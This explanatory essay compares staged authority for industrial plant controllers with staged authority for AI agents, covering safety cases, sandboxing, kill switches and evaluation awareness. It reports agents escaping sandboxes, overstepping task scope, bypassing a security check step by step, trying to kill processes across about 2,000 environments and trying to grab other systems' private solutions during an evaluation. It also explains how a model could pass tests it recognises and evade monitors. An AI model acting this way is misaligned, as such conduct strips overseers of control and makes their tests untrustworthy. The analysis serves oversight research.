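On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of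 capability. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. A safety case need not include a threshold for passing, so much depends on who can reject it. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the company's decisions.

The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is brief. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks, and OpenAI said in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. None of the companies behind the systems at Fadhili, Borouge and Port Arthur has announced holding back a system for similar reasons.

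### When a test can act

Shadow mode can't harm a plant because the controller's output isn't connected to any valve. An agent's actions depend on the results of its earlier ones, so a realistic test has to give it working tools. The closest equivalent for a plant controller is closed-loop simulation, but a simulated column has no connection to the real one, and the controller doesn't look for one. An agent's sandbox runs on real computers that may share a network with other systems, and the agent may try to get around the sandbox's restrictions if they interfere with its task.

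The test environments at OpenAI therefore gave models authority that nobody had decided to grant. ITPro links similar incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by an outside testing firm, and also mentions that agents hacked an Australian government website. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that 80 incidents at the company showed a "loss of control". A trial is harmless only if its outputs cannot take effect, and instructing the model not to act, as in the GitHub case, doesn't ensure that.

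OpenAI now wants to train its frontier models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of this isolation, much as a plant might run drills on its fallback. The isolation makes the research stage safer but less informative about real use. According to IT之家, employees can then give a model in internal use access to the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. That step widens many limits at once, whereas engineers would do better to widen a heater's limits one at a time.

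### Six conditions that make staging work in a plant

| Condition in a plant | Does it hold for agents? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few numeric actions, each with a clamp | Partly | Limits fit money and access, but not the content of a message |
| A known fallback | Partly | People can take over the work, but can't undo every action |
| An independent shutdown system | Partly | The stop is separate from the job, but someone or something must first recognise the danger |
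| Slow dynamics | Rarely | An agent can do a lot before anyone looks |
| A measurable result | For some tasks | Much office work has no equivalent of a steam meter |
| A controller that doesn't react to being tested | Not reliably | A language model may recognise a test |

BCOOLER chose 12 settings, and its software could rule out every forbidden value in advance. Amounts of money can be limited in a similar way. A $50 limit on each refund a customer-service agent grants resembles a move limit, and by itself it allows a $400 refund in eight parts. A limit of $500 a day in total acts as a clamp and caps the loss from refunds whatever the agent does. But the agent also writes emails, and no numeric bound separates a good email from one that reveals a customer's address.

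Context matters too, since code that is routinely sent to a team's private store would be leaked if sent to a public one. Limits on individual actions can also miss harmful combinations, as the heater's clamps could. In one of OpenAI's cases, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence bypassed a security check.

For most of the work that agents do today, a person who did it until recently can take over if the agent fails. Undoing what the agent has done is harder. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would contain one or two, although they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Claude classified the actions one at a time for this estimate, and an action that looks reversible may not be. For example, OpenAI quickly withdrew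 what its model had published on GitHub, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it.

The closest equivalent to a safety instrumented system is OpenAI's *Control Room*, which can cut off any research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an order. Raj explains that the stop is built into the software that runs the models because researchers' own code changes too often to carry critical protections. Engineers separate a plant's safety system from its control system for a similar reason. If Control Room fails, the models produce nothing, which is a clearer safe state than the one AWS's cooling failed to reach in Tokyo.

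A plant's safety system trips on a measured pressure or temperature, while Control Room waits for a person or a monitoring model to decide that something is wrong. Under the August rules, the alert and the decision could take 30 minutes each, so the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total. The model in the GitHub case needed an hour to get out of its sandbox. A monitor that orders the stop itself would be much faster, but it may miss the same problems as the model it watches. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests and no count of stops or false alarms, and that a stopped job's other programs may keep running. Closing a steam valve has a predictable effect on a column, but cutting off an agent leaves in place whatever it had already started.

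Agents' speed makes all of this harder. In one session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 computing environments before the classifier stopped it. The heater's operator had four minutes between the alarm and the clamp. A company can slow an agent down, for instance by holding its outgoing emails for ten minutes and its deletions for a day, but it then loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

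An agent's results are also harder to measure than a plant's. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes, and the most productive users may have been the first to adopt the mode. An agent can also pursue the measure instead of the task. A chiller controller can do this too, by exploiting a badly calibrated sensor, but it can't search for the answers as an agent can. During one evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to get them.

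### Tests that an agent can recognise

A column's policy has no input that reveals whether engineers are testing it, so given the same readings it chooses moves the same way in a trial as in routine service. A language model's inputs can include clues that a situation is artificial, such as an empty mailbox or a suspiciously convenient password. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass every check and then misbehave once it has more authority. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests.

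Suppose a model would take a harmful shortcut in a fraction $p$ of real situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of $n$ tests, its chance of passing them all is

$$(1-p)^{\,n(1-r)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and 50 tests, a model that recognises none of them as tests has a 0.5 percent chance of passing. If it recognises 45 of the 50, the chance is 59 percent. Another 50 tests of the same kind would only lower this to 35 percent, so making the tests more realistic helps more than adding tests.

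OpenAI's published incidents don't demonstrate this effect. Its models misbehaved during testing, and the one that bypassed a security check described its actions both to the user and in its reasoning. Some failures appeared only in real use, but OpenAI attributes this to the length of the sessions, which its earlier evaluations didn't match. An outside observer would struggle to distinguish that explanation from evaluation awareness, because both would produce good test results followed by bad behavior in use.

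Building tests from real sessions, as OpenAI did after its pause, should reduce both problems. Anthropic took a related precaution with its human testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Companies can also monitor a model's reasoning during real work, but OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

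The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could subvert its safeguards without leaving a trace, its record in tests and internal use would look clean whether or not it had done so.

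### Whether earlier steps still count as evidence

Supporters of stepwise authority can point to OpenAI's long-running model. Its failures came to light while a limited group was using it under monitoring, and the company could withdraw it, change it and restore limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so limited deployment has to accompany testing. External limits also remain useful when the model changes. For example, the $500 daily cap applies to any model the customer-service company installs, as long as the payment system enforces it. Anthropic found that 80 percent of actions through its public interface came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

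Critics can answer that plant operators learn from each stage because the controller keeps doing the same job. An agent that has edited files without trouble for 1,000 sessions has shown little about how it would handle customers' money. A new model may also attempt things the old one never tried. Earlier models stopped when they hit the sandbox's restrictions, so the sandbox's good record came partly from models that hadn't tested it.

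According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The threshold would be based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the threshold, just as a column could leave its safe conditions without changing the reading of the one sensor that defines its operating envelope.

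The critics' argument is much stronger against relying on an agent's record of good behavior than against relying on external limits. An agent can gain authority in much the same way as a chiller controller if people can undo its actions, other software enforces its caps and someone checks the result, but not if it has broad access and its makers rely on its conduct in tests. The sandbox failures also show that a limit that holds against one model may fail against a more capable one, so companies need to retest their limits with every more capable model.

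OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine some of this evidence. On 16 November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the assessors will get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints and monitoring systems. Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. The assessors' announced job is to assess and report, so OpenAI still decides whether to advance a model.
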